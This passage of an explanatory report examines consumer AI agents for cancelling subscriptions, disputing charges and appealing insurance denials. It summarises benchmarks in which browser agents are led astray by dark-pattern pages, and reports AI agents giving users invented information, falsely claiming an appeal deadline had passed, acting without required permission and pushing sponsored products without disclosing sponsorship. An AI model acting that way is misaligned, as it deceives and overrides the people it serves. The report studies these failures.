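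Muse is free for most uses, with paid plans at $20 and $100 a month for heavy users. It runs on a separate virtual computer in Meta's cloud, with a browser the user can watch, and connects to the apps the user chooses. It had 2.5 million downloads by late September and more than 10 million by mid-November. Meta advertises Muse for tasks such as lowering a bill, filling in forms and negotiating. Cancelling is one of many things a user might ask it to do.

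Neither company publishes a success rate in these descriptions of its product. Rocket Money says a cancellation takes 2 to 10 business days, but not how often one fails. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, promoted a challenge in which users would try to find $1,000 in savings with Muse. Eric Hal Schwartz, a reporter, tried it and saved $35, according to TechRadar's *I challenged Meta's Muse AI to find me $1,000*. Others reported finding cheaper insurance and forgotten subscriptions, but many of the early examples came from Meta's own staff. Schwartz's result proves little, since a person with few unwanted subscriptions has little to save, but it is the only figure here from somebody with no stake in the product.

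Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts in which Meta employees said Muse had given them made-up information about purchases and sent messages apparently meant for other people. One employee who had never discussed banking with Muse received two bank balances during a chat about fishing weather. Another got a reminder about a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, and a colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Reuters gives no rate for these errors, and a company's staff will naturally report problems to each other. But an invented confirmation that a subscription had been cancelled would be worse than a plain failure, because the customer would stop checking.

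PYMNTS's *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (2026) describes agents that read the inbox and the card statement as turning forgotten subscriptions into "one-word cancellations". One word can start a cancellation, but the process may take two weeks and may end with a request for a password.

### What happens when the page is a trap

Researchers have tested browser agents on manipulative pages under controlled conditions. The largest experiment, Stanford University's *DECEPTICON*, has 700 tasks. Of these, 600 use small websites that an AI pipeline generated and people checked, rejecting almost 70% of the candidates. The other 100 come from real websites, which the researchers stored so that every agent would see the same page.

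Each task has a goal, such as buying a bouquet for under $30, and one dark pattern, such as a box already ticked for premium delivery. The researchers recorded whether the agent reached the goal and, separately, whether the dark pattern worked. Every agent tried every task ten times and had at most 15 steps. The generated tasks also had a version without the dark pattern, on which the agents reached the goal at least 98.7% of the time.

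The researchers also gave the tasks to 200 people without telling them about the dark patterns. The first four agents in the table use the same basic software with different models. The last two use browsing software called Magnitude and Browser-Use.

| Who did the task | Goal reached, generated sites | Dark pattern worked, generated sites | Dark pattern worked, real sites | Dark pattern worked, obstruction tasks |
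|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.6% | 78.5% | 71.4% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.7% | 75.6% | 68.0% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 74.0% | 66.8% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 70.8% | 69.9% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with Magnitude | 20.8% | 68.3% | 67.5% | 91.7% |
| o3 with Browser-Use | 36.5% | 59.6% | 55.0% | 85.7% |
| People | 81.0% | 31.0% | 33.4% | 44.0% |

Every agent fell for the dark patterns more often than people did. Obstruction was the most effective kind against every agent except Claude Sonnet 4, which fell for false signs of popularity slightly more often. People had trouble with obstruction too, but they recovered more often. The rates at which they triggered the pattern and reached the goal add up to 112%, so they did both in at least 12% of attempts.

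The researchers suggest that the agents are vulnerable because they are trained to follow instructions. An agent may treat an official-looking message on the page as another instruction, where a person would close it without reading it. Obstructive sites also add steps that don't fit the agent's original plan.

The rate of close to 100% in the obstruction column shows that pages built to divert these agents nearly always did so. It comes from 80 generated tasks and only five more from real websites. The category combines difficult cancellation with hidden prices, so there is no separate rate for cancelling. Also, 15 steps would be too few for the 32 actions that the FTC describes at Uber. The figure doesn't measure how often agents fail to cancel an ordinary newspaper subscription, which usually takes a few clicks.

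### Do better models resist better?

*DECEPTICON* tested four sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL, a Chinese model, and found that larger versions did worse. The share of tasks on which the dark pattern worked rose from 38.5% at 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 73.7% at 72 billion. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash more room to reason, from 256 tokens (words or parts of words) to 16,384, raised the rate from 37.6% to 71.2%. Extra reasoning made no difference for OpenAI's o3.

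The researchers conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, but this may be partly because weaker agents often fail before they reach a dark pattern. The smallest Qwen model reached its goal in only 11.7% of attempts and triggered the dark pattern in 38.5%, so in about half of its attempts it did neither. The 72-billion-parameter version reached its goal more than three times as often, at 38.6%, and a user would surely choose it over the small one despite the higher rate of manipulation. The comparison between companies' models doesn't show the same trend, since GPT-5 did somewhat better than the older GPT-4o on both measures.

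The air fryer cases suggest there is also a real effect, since extra reasoning gave the model more opportunity to reason its way to accepting the seller's claim. The researchers found other failures in which the agent recognized the trick and fell for it anyway. One page asked whether the user opposed not allowing the site to share personal information. The model correctly identified this as a deceptive double negative and then chose the wrong answer.

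When the researchers put definitions and examples of dark patterns in the agent's instructions, the patterns became 12% less effective on average. Using a second model to inspect each page and point out the manipulative element reduced their effectiveness by an average of 28.6%. Agents reached the goal in 23.4% of tasks with no defence, 42.6% with the warning and 58.3% with the second model. Both defences worked best against countdown timers and claims of popularity, which an agent can ignore. They helped less against patterns that take several extra steps to get round, as obstruction often does, even when the second model had pointed out the pattern.

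### Other experiments, and people as supervisors

Ersoy and colleagues ran a smaller study with six web agents on a test site called TrickyArena. According to the summary in *Don't Click That* (2026), a single dark pattern diverted the agent from its task in 41% of cases, and stronger agents were more susceptible. The 41% rate is well below the rates in *DECEPTICON*, and the difference could come from the pages, the agents or the definition of failure. Telling the agents to avoid dark patterns, in increasingly specific terms, cut their susceptibility by about 32% on average.

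Ersoy and colleagues also tested the agents with and without vision. With vision, most agents completed fewer tasks and fell for more dark patterns. Some dark patterns are visual, such as making one button bright and the other faint, and an agent that reads only the page's text doesn't see them. The effect of vision may help explain the higher rates in *DECEPTICON*, which tested only agents that could see the page. Cancellation agents may still need vision, because many pages make no sense without their layout.

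*SusBench* (2025) comes closer to ordinary browsing. It inserted dark patterns into live pages on 55 websites as the agent loaded them, using 123 designs of nine types in 313 tasks, and tested five agents as well as people. Agents and people were both particularly vulnerable to preselected options, trick wording and hidden information, and both resisted the more obvious tricks. The large gap between agents and people in *DECEPTICON* may therefore be partly due to its generated pages.

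A person could supervise the agent and catch its mistakes. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared agents, people, and people overseeing agents on 16 types of dark pattern. The agents often failed to recognise the patterns, and even when they did, they tended to put finishing the task first. Human oversight helped avoid more of the patterns, but it took mental effort. It also narrowed the supervisors' attention to what the agent was doing, so they could miss other things on the page.

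Consumer agents are meant to save their users' attention, but one that needs watching through a seven-screen cancellation saves some clicking and very little time. It would be more practical for the agent to interrupt the user once, showing the final page and asking a question such as "This pauses your plan for three months. Is that what you want?" Researchers are also trying to fix the agents themselves. *Don't Click That* proposes a way to train them to resist deceptive pages without losing their ability to do the task. *Visual Authority Drift* (2026) studies how the presentation of choices can lead agents to go beyond what their users authorised.

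### Real forms on 456 websites

In all of these experiments the website let the agent in. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand sent an agent to the websites of data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, which had made no arrangement to let it in. Under California law, people can ask a data broker what information it holds about them, and the broker must provide a way to ask.

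A request to a data broker is much like a cancellation. The company earns nothing from making it easy, the route often begins deep in a privacy policy, and there may be a form and an identity check. Sun and colleagues took 475 links from California's official register of data brokers and removed 19 sites they could not reach, leaving 456. Between November 2025 and January 2026, one researcher in California worked through 100 of them by hand, using personal details. The team used those 100 sites to choose the best instructions for the agent, then ran it on the rest in February 2026.

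The agent had to find how to make a request, explore the form, record what it saw and identify any dark patterns. With the best instructions, it reliably detected several obstruction patterns and explained them accurately. But unstable operation and security barriers reduced the number of tasks it completed, and Sun and colleagues conclude that this kind of audit still benefits from human oversight.

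They trace the failures to different points in the agent's loop. When observing a page, the agent had a poor sense of which elements stood out visually. When reasoning, it sometimes guessed where to go next. When acting, it ran into CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to tell people from software, and left forms incomplete. They acknowledge that a different design or training might remove some of these problems.

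Even a completed run stopped before the final request. The human researcher never sent it, to avoid burdening the brokers, and the agent followed the same procedure. A real request might then lead to an emailed link, a demand for identification or a long wait for a reply. Some of the barriers may be justified. A data broker that sent personal files to any software giving a name and address would help identity thieves, and Sun and colleagues accept that the same check can be a reasonable safeguard in one place and an excessive burden in another. Streaming services have a weaker case for such checks, since a stranger gains nothing by cancelling someone's subscription.

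### Tricked or turned away

The audit and the dark-pattern experiments found different kinds of failure. In *DECEPTICON*, agents operated the sites almost perfectly once the researchers removed the manipulation, so the failures came from the agents' judgement. In the audit, the agent often judged the sites correctly but failed to operate them. A company trying to keep subscribers could exploit either weakness, and a cancellation agent has to overcome both in the same visit.

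The evidence on judgement is also getting old. The models in the *DECEPTICON* table date from 2024 and 2025, and the agents that people can buy in late 2026 use newer ones. Muse, for example, runs on Muse Spark, which none of the 2025 experiments included. Newer models are better at long tasks, so they should get lost less often and complete more forms. It is harder to guess whether they are better at resisting sales pressure, because the Qwen results conflict with the comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5.

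The method Sheil and colleagues used on news sites could show whether agents succeed at cancelling. Someone could take out real subscriptions, tell Muse, Rowan and a few other agents to cancel them, record how often each asked for help, and check the next two card statements for further charges. That would give a success rate measured independently of the companies that sell the agents, on sites where customers want to cancel.

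## Can an agent help people contest charges?

Cancelling a subscription means dealing with the company that sells it, but someone contesting a charge can often write instead to the bank that issued the card, an insurer's appeals department, or an ombudsman, an official who settles complaints against companies. These bodies accept letters, so the agent doesn't have to get through a hostile website. The law also often requires them to answer by a set date. The agent's main job is to collect the facts and set them out clearly, which language models do well.

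A letter also leaves a record. In a test from *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), an agent acting for an insurer falsely told a customer that the time to appeal had run out. A company will find it harder to turn away a customer who has the denial, the deadline and a dated appeal in writing.

### An $18 dispute, step by step

Federal law lets American credit-card holders dispute "billing errors", which include charges they didn't authorise and charges for services the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. The federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets out the steps in *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*. The cardholder's written notice must reach the bank within 60 days after the bank sent the first statement showing the error. The bank must acknowledge the notice within 30 days and resolve the dispute within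 two complete billing cycles or 90 days, whichever comes first. Until the dispute is resolved, the cardholder may withhold the disputed amount, and the bank may not try to collect it or report it as overdue.

Suppose the driver whom the parking app charged twice gets a statement on the 5th of each month, and both $18 charges appear on the 5 March statement. The dispute notice has to reach the bank by 4 May. An agent that reads statements could spot the identical charges within days. If the bank receives the agent's notice on 12 March, it has to acknowledge the notice by 11 April and decide by 5 June, when the second full billing cycle ends.

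The agent might draft this: "My March statement shows two $18 charges for parking on 20 February. I parked once that day, as the attached receipt shows. Please credit the second charge." The message then needs only the driver's name and account number. The agent needs the statement and the receipt as evidence, and it can probably find them in the driver's email. A careful agent would also look for a second receipt, since a second stay would explain the second charge.

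Some of the facts are in neither place, so the agent has to ask the driver to confirm that they parked only once and that nobody else with permission to use the card, such as a spouse, parked that day. If it asserts this without asking, it is making it up. The bank may request a signed statement, but it may not demand an affidavit or a statement under penalty of perjury. It also may not reject the claim just because the driver ignored a request for documents, though it can close the investigation if it has nothing else to go on.

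The driver doesn't have to fill in the parking company's form first, because the rule lets cardholders go straight to the bank over services they didn't receive. Like the driver, the bank may find that an $18 charge isn't worth the effort. Investigating it could easily cost more than $18, and the rule lets the bank credit the account without investigating. After the deadline for investigating, the bank can't reverse the credit, even if evidence for the merchant turns up later.

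The bank can recover the money through a chargeback, which reverses the payment through the merchant's bank under the rules of the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard. The parking company can accept the loss or send evidence that the charge was right, such as a record of a second stay. The networks' time limits and evidence requirements for this stage are separate from the legal deadlines that protect the driver. Merchants usually pay a fee for each chargeback, so a parking company that relied on paperwork to deter drivers could face both fees and paperwork on hundreds of disputes.

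The procedure doesn't cover complaints about the quality of something the customer accepted. It also gives little help with a forgotten subscription, because the customer agreed to the charge and forgetting isn't a billing error. The customer has a much stronger claim if a charge arrives after a confirmed cancellation, so a cancellation agent should keep the confirmation. Once a bank has followed the procedure, it doesn't have to consider substantially the same claim again, so an agent gains nothing by resending the letter and can waste a good claim with a careless first one.

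Debit cards come under a different rule. The bank may credit the customer provisionally, then withdraw the credit if it finds no error, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*.

The right to an answer by a deadline also doesn't guarantee that the customer wins, and it does little for someone whose bank replies on time but wrongly. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), people who complained to the bureau about billing disputes in 2025 said that card issuers typically sided with the merchant, even when the customer had sent documents. These were dissatisfied customers, so their experience may not be typical.

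### Appeals against health insurers

Insurers on the US government's health insurance marketplaces denied 20% of claims in 2023, according to Axios' *RTP startup uses AI to fight health insurance denials* (2025). A denied treatment can cost thousands of dollars, so appealing is worth far more effort than contesting a parking charge. It also takes more work, because the patient has to match medical evidence to the insurer's policy before a deadline, often while ill.

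Several services now use AI to write appeals against health insurance denials. Claimable charges $50 a case. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* reports that it covers 28 conditions and 90 treatments, and that it restricts its software to a chosen set of medical studies, insurance law, earlier appeals and clinical policies to stop it inventing sources. Counterforce Health, a nonprofit, does similar work for free. Its software also powers the *Triage Health Appeals Navigator*, which a cancer charity offers to patients.

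Claimable says that about three in four of its users get their denials reversed. The website of CareYaya, a company connected to Counterforce's co-founder, gives a figure of more than 70% for Counterforce's trial period. Neither figure comes with an explanation of how it was measured. For comparison, the anonymous blog Smart Insurance AI (2026) cites KFF, a health policy research group, for a 44% success rate among internal appeals generally.

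The gap between 75% and 44% could exist even if AI letters don't help. Claimable chooses which conditions and treatments to cover and presumably prefers those where appeals tend to succeed. Patients who pay $50 probably also have better cases than average. A fair test would give the tool to half of a group of similar patients and compare how many in each half got their treatment.

The tools could help a great deal even if their letters were no better than anyone else's. Suppose insurers deny 1,000 patients, ten appeal, and four or five win, a success rate of about 44%. If a free tool led 100 to appeal and the rate stayed the same, 44 would win. The extra appeals might be weaker on average, but the gain would still be large. Low-income patients would have the most to gain, since they are among the least likely to contest a denial.

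iHeart's *AI Helps Woman Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (2025) tells a story that fits this account. A patient called Reisen used Counterforce to produce an 11-page letter, which went to Pennsylvania's insurance regulator, and on the third appeal the insurer approved the medication. The insurer said the AI had no influence: its reviewer had overlooked an ADHD diagnosis in the earlier rounds. If so, the letter's quality didn't matter, but appealing again did. Researchers behind the *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) likewise note that some reviewers barely consider the letters they receive.

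### Handling a whole case

Besides writing the letter, someone may have to find out which insurer should pay, get a doctor's statement, send records to the right office and ring back when nobody replies. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) contains 47 simulations of this work, built from real cases that expert patient advocates had reviewed. In one, a patient covered by two public insurance programmes, Medicare and Medicaid, needs a new walker.

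The agents had to find out who held which information, contact them and act within deadlines. The simulation checked every action when the agent took it. To pass, an agent had to achieve every required outcome, get permission for protected actions, rely only on facts it had confirmed, and avoid prohibited actions. Each of 14 AI models attempted every case three times.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best, reaching the required outcomes in 81.6% of its runs but passing every check in only 52.5%. It passed all three attempts in 27.7% of the cases. Muse Spark 1.2, from the family of models behind Meta's Muse agent, reached the outcomes in 52.5% of its runs and passed every check in 44.0%. Together, the 14 models reached the required outcomes in 921 runs but broke a procedural rule in 254 of them, most often by acting without a necessary permission.

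These failures would be easy to miss. A patient who gets the walker may never learn that the agent sent medical records to a clinic without asking. Similarly, in a billing dispute, an agent could win back the $18 by claiming, without checking, that the driver's spouse hadn't parked there. The customer would be pleased, but the bank would have relied on an invented statement.

When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two of the models a verified procedure for each case, the models' pass rates rose from 29.8% to 91.5% and from 44.0% to 97.2%. The models could follow a procedure but struggled to find one. This is encouraging for card disputes, where the law already sets out the procedure, but less so for an insurance denial that passes between two insurers and a clinic.

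### Better writing and better results

The most thorough evidence on financial complaints, which include disputed fees and refunds, comes from Shin, Kim and Shin's *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (2023). They ran AI-detection software on more than a million complaints made to the CFPB between March 2015 and March 2024. The share classed as probably AI-written was close to zero before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and reached 9.8% by the end of the period. Among complaints made after the release, companies gave some relief for 49.3% of the probably AI-written ones and 39.9% of the probably human-written ones.

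People who use AI may differ from those who don't in ways that affect the outcome. Shin and colleagues therefore estimated the benefit of AI from differences between ZIP codes in internet access and English proficiency, which affect who uses AI but shouldn't otherwise affect a company's decision. They found a benefit of about 10 percentage points. In their experiments, ChatGPT rewrote 20 real complaints to be clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts, and 301 people rated, on a scale of 1 to 7, how likely they would be to offer compensation. The rewritten complaints scored about 0.3 points higher than the originals.

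In a pilot study, complaints that had won money from real companies scored only 0.55 points higher than those that had won nothing. Better wording made more than half as much difference, so its effect is larger than it sounds. The raters had no money at stake, unlike a bank deciding whether to refund a fee, but the two kinds of evidence point the same way.

"Relief" here includes corrections to a record and is rarely a refund. In 2025, fewer than 1% of the complaints that the CFPB sent to companies ended in money for the customer, though the figure was 12% for credit cards. The advantage may also shrink as more people use AI, since polished complaints stand out less when they are common. But some of the benefit came from making the complaint easier to understand, and that should last.

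### When everyone can write a long letter

In *The five-minute complaint and the five-day investigation*, Buck (2026), the head of a financial advice group, writes about complaints that look more authoritative than their evidence justifies. Making complaints easier to write saves customers effort but doesn't reduce the work of checking the claims.

In February 2026, Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told the country's financial regulator that it estimated, from a small sample, that AI had probably contributed to 35% of the replies people send after it gives its first view of a case. Some letters cited laws and past decisions that don't exist. Professional representatives, who can take up to 30% of any award, had sent submissions of about 200 pages in response to decisions of six to eight pages. Checking such documents leaves staff less time for other people's complaints. The service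 also saw benefits from AI, especially for people who face a language barrier or struggle to explain themselves in writing.

Similar accounts come from elsewhere. Australia's financial complaints authority told Capital Brief that it received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23% in a year (*AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system*). South Korean insurers told The Korea Times (2026) that they have seen complaints citing invented statutes and precedents, and that they can't dismiss a complaint just because AI wrote it. New Zealand's insurance ombudsman has warned that wrong advice from chatbots gives people unrealistic expectations (Lucas, 2026, *IFSO warns consumers to verify AI-generated complaint advice*).

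AI is rarely the only explanation for a rise in complaints. Complaints to Britain's Property Ombudsman were over 50% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) mentions housing reform and greater awareness of consumers' rights as well as AI. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collected 84 surges in demand across 11 jurisdictions that officials or reputable outside sources had linked to AI. In 87% of them, people used AI to produce text and did the rest themselves. The paper does not claim that AI caused the surges, and some began before ChatGPT.

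### How many of the claims are false?

The CFPB received 1.7 million complaints in 2023, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. Of the 2025 complaints, 88% concerned credit reports, the records of borrowing and repayment that lenders consult. The agency blames the increase on credit repair firms, which charge people to improve those records, and on social media influencers and AI agents that help "bad actors" send duplicate and spurious complaints. WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026) also mentions two innocent explanations: more people know about the agency, and fewer can afford to overlook a wrongful charge.

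Companies returned about 469,800 of the 2025 complaints as suspected fraud and 63,200 as the work of unauthorised third parties, together about 9% of the 6 million complaints the agency sent them. They returned another 302,200 as duplicates. But the companies were judging complaints against themselves, and one of the three big credit bureaus (the companies that compile credit reports) made more than 90% of the suspected-fraud returns. That bureau either receives far more fraudulent complaints than its rivals or applies the label much more readily.

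Meanwhile the bureaus made more corrections. The CFPB reported in June 2026 that the three bureaus had closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Complaints roughly doubled in that time, so the success rate probably fell, but about 800,000 more complaints ended in a change for the consumer. The size of the increase is uncertain because the bureaus had been defining this category differently. They may also have deleted some accurate entries because that was cheaper than checking them. Still, more people can get what they are owed even as the success rate falls, and an agency that tracks only the rate would miss this.

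Evidence from elsewhere is thinner. A manager at Beyond Housing, a British housing provider, told CustomerSure, which sells customer feedback software, that complaints had risen but a smaller share were found to be justified. The British ombudsman's 35% measures the use of AI, not how many of the people using it were wrong.

### What the complaint bodies did

Some bodies have tried to improve the letters. The Financial Ombudsman Service published guidelines for consumers and new guidance for its own staff. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) tells public agencies how to recognise AI-written complaints and notes that AI helps vulnerable people put a problem into words. Barnet, a London council, may ask for a shorter version of a complaint before it starts work and may take longer than its published deadlines, according to *Using AI to help you with your complaint*. Using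 AI to save time could therefore delay the answer.

Since February 2026 the CFPB has told people to dispute a credit report with the credit bureau before complaining to the agency, and it makes them attest to their eligibility, according to Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*. It also requires users to log in with codes sent to their email and mobile phone, and third parties to disclose their involvement. The credit bureaus' trade association had asked for two-factor login and a limit on complaints per phone number, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*.

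The login codes are a modest burden for someone with a genuine complaint, and they make it harder to file thousands of complaints in other people's names. An agent can still draft the complaint if its user is there to enter the code. Consumer groups object mainly to the other requirements. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center told the Consumer Federation of America that nothing in the law creating the CFPB requires people to contact the bureaus first. NCLC's *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026) describes the statements people must now agree to as onerous and legally dubious.

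In the cases Schmitz and colleagues collected, 14 governments or agencies responded by adding friction, such as fees or access limits, and 21 introduced AI tools of their own. Friction is quick to introduce and has stopped earlier surges, but it deters poorer and less digitally skilled people most. Schmitz and colleagues prefer simpler forms and secure digital identity, which take much longer to build. A complaint body that adds friction to stop false claims also deters some people who came to it because a company had worn them down.

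### The credit-repair precedent

American law already lets companies disregard some claims because of who wrote them. A person who finds a mistake on a credit report can dispute it with the bureau or directly with the lender that supplied the information. Congress provided for direct disputes in a 2003 law, and regulators published the detailed rules in the Federal Register (2009). Under those rules, now the CFPB's, the lender doesn't have to investigate a direct dispute if it reasonably believes that a credit repair organisation sent or prepared the dispute, or supplied the form.

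Congress put this exemption in the 2003 law itself to stop credit repair firms from using the new right to swamp lenders with disputes, many over accurately recorded debts. A firm can profit even if only some of these disputes succeed, and some may succeed because a lender finds it cheaper to delete the information than to investigate. The CFPB still describes businesses that try to raise credit scores by disputing accurate information.

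The exemption also affects people with valid claims. If a lender wrongly records a late payment and the borrower, unsure how to object, pays a firm to write the letter, the lender may disregard it. The exemption applies to nonprofit organisations that do the same work too, so it can't be aimed only at the profit motive. The harm is hard to measure, because a lender that doesn't investigate never finds out whether the borrower was right.

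The borrower can still go to the credit bureau, which must pass the dispute to the lender, and the lender must then investigate (Fratkin, 2025). This limits the damage for borrowers who know they can do this. But many people complained to the CFPB in 2025 that the bureaus had simply accepted the lender's word.

A paid agent that drafts credit-report disputes would probably count as a credit repair organisation, since the legal definition covers almost anyone who takes payment for helping to improve a person's credit record. A general chatbot that someone uses to write their own letter probably wouldn't. But a lender can decline to investigate a dispute if it reasonably believes that a credit repair organisation prepared it, and letters from the same software can look alike.

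The card-billing rule has no such exemption. It controls volume by requiring specific facts, setting a deadline and giving each claim one proper investigation, whoever drafted the notice. That seems a better model for AI-written claims. Shin and colleagues found that AI-written complaints at first spread fastest in areas where more people had limited English. A rule that let companies ignore AI-written letters would therefore harm some of the people who have the most trouble writing their own.

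## Does the agent serve the consumer or the company that built it?

Credit repair firms are paid by their customers, yet some charge them to dispute accurate records. A consumer agent can have a more serious conflict of interest, because its maker may also earn money from shops, advertisers or data buyers. A loyal agent acts in its user's interest rather than that of its maker or anyone who pays the maker.

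An agent asked to find a cheaper phone plan might recommend a carrier that pays the agent's maker $100 per new customer, or a plan the maker sells itself. The maker might also sell what the agent learned from the user's phone bills, or advertise a haggling skill the agent doesn't have. An agent with no such conflict might still misread a contract and commit the user to two years. The user loses out each time, but a ban on commissions wouldn't prevent the misreading, and a more accurate model wouldn't stop the data sale.

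### When the model knows who the sponsors are

In a Capitol Forum opinion piece, *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, Owens and Law (2026) argue that AI agents are probably not on their users' side. They rely on a study by researchers at Princeton University and the University of Washington. *Ads in AI Chatbots* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 23 language models to recommend flights for a booking company that earned commissions from a few airlines. The models' instructions encouraged them to favour those airlines but left the choice to them. When users could take either a cheaper flight or a sponsored one costing nearly twice as much, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

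In a second test, the user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor. The models often brought up a sponsored flight anyway, and the researchers checked whether the models mentioned the sponsorship. The table shows results for five of the newer models.

| Model | Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight | Didn't disclose the sponsorship after bringing up a sponsored flight |
|---|---|---|
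| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Claude recommended the sponsored flight least often, but when it mentioned a sponsored alternative, it almost never told the user who was paying. The models misled people by omission, sometimes leaving out the price as well. The researchers found no false statements about either flight in any model's answers.

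Wu and colleagues also varied the commission from 1% to 20% and the user's wealth from $400 to $200,000. They modelled the log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight as α + β(c₂ − c₁)/w + γ·r·c₁, where c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₂ the price of the cheaper one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. β measures how strongly a model responds to the user's extra cost, and γ how strongly it responds to the company's commission. Most models responded to the user's cost, while the size of the commission had a less consistent effect. But α, the basic tendency to favour the sponsor, was moderate to high for almost all of them.

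That tendency is expensive for users. If a sponsored flight costs $1,200, a rival costs $650 and the commission is 10%, recommending the sponsored flight costs the user an extra $550 and earns the company $120. An agent that gave equal weight to the user's money and the company's would never recommend the sponsored flight.

These experiments show what models do when a company asks them to favour sponsors, but not how many companies ask. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026, but a labelled advert next to an answer is different from an instruction that shapes the answer. Companies do face pressure to earn money from advertising, which *Ads that Talk Back* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) attributes to the cost of running chatbots. A model that promotes a sponsor may also be persuasive. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something* cites a review of 121 randomized trials in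 which AI models changed people's attitudes and behaviour as effectively as humans did.

### Charging people what they can afford

The models in the flight study also treated richer and poorer users differently. They recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time on average when the request suggested a privileged background, compared with 49% when it suggested a disadvantaged one. Ticket prices were the same for both groups, but the wealthier users would have paid more on average for the same trip.

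Consumer groups worry about a more direct version, surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to set a price for each customer. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* calls agents "a dream scenario" for it, because they get more data, trust and access than earlier software, with less responsibility. An agent has to know its user's budget to shop well. If someone tells an agent to spend up to $400 on a washing machine and the shop finds out, the shop has little reason to offer the machine for $320. The Regulatory Review's *A Modern Consumer Bill of Rights in the Age of AI* adds that agents may share data with other AI systems, so a fitness coach's notes could end up in a profile used to price insurance.

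Owens and Law cite Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, as saying that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who didn't. Walmart runs Sparky, so nobody should expect it to save customers money. The figure doesn't show that Sparky caused the extra spending, since people planning a big shop may be more likely to ask for help. Owens and Law nonetheless call 35% "the floor" and expect the increase to grow as such agents collect more data.

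A shopping agent could raise the price its user pays by passing their budget on to the seller, or lower it by concealing the budget. The economics blog post *Privacy and prices* (2026) suggests training an agent to pose as a customer who won't pay much.

In August 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a draft policy about what it calls personalized pricing. Novak (2026) reports in *Trump's FTC Wants You to Call Surveillance Pricing 'Personalized Pricing'* that the agency says it has no authority to ban the practice in all circumstances, but that companies may be breaking the law if they don't tell customers how their data affects a price. The Center for American Progress argues in *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* that the agency should go beyond disclosure and limit how companies use the data.

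### Honey, Unrollme and DoNotPay

Consumer tools had conflicts of interest before AI agents. Honey, a browser extension that PayPal bought for $4 billion in 2020, offers to find coupon codes when people shop online. Disputes over Honey concern who controls the codes and who collects the commission.

Shops that pay for referrals usually give the commission to whoever's link the buyer clicked last. YouTubers and other content creators allege that the checkout pop-up from PayPal's Honey replaced their links with its own, so PayPal collected money they had earned. A federal judge dismissed their suit in November 2025 because they hadn't shown that their contracts with merchants entitled them to the commissions (Bloomberg Government, *PayPal's Honey Sheds Influencers' Affiliate Link Hijacking Suit*, 2025). They tried again, this time citing contract terms, and on 22 June 2026 the judge allowed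 every claim to proceed. By August the case had reached discovery, in which each side has to hand over evidence (PPC Land, 2026).

Honey's users have had less success. A group in Britain alleged that Honey promised the "best" discount codes while the merchants it worked with controlled which codes appeared. *Orrick Secures Dismissal of Class Action Against PayPal Over Subsidiary's Marketing Claims* (Black, 2026) reports that a different federal judge dismissed their case for good on 15 June 2026. The judge found that the users had received some benefit from their purchases and hadn't connected the money they sought, Honey's commission, to any loss of their own. MediaPost's *PayPal's Honey Users Want Appeals Court To Revive Lawsuit* (2026) reports that they have appealed. A similar American consumer case was still pending in June.

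The different results suggest that an agent's user would struggle to win damages over a bad recommendation. A creator can point to a commission promised by contract, but a shopper has to prove that Honey withheld a better code, which the shopper never saw.

Unrollme, which helped people unsubscribe from unwanted emails, earned money from the contents of their inboxes. When some people refused to give it access at sign-up, it told them, "Don't worry, we won't touch your personal stuff." The FTC (2019) alleged that this was false because the company passed users' emailed receipts to its parent, Slice Technologies, which sold information about purchases. More than 20,000 people who had first refused later granted access, according to MediaPost. The settlement required Unrollme to delete personal information it had collected.

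Users had already sued Unrollme and lost because they had accepted a privacy policy that mentioned the data sales. The FTC instead based its case on the message on the screen and won a settlement. Rocket Money's Rowan asks for the same kind of email access to spot free trials, so its users also depend on what the company does with the rest of their email.

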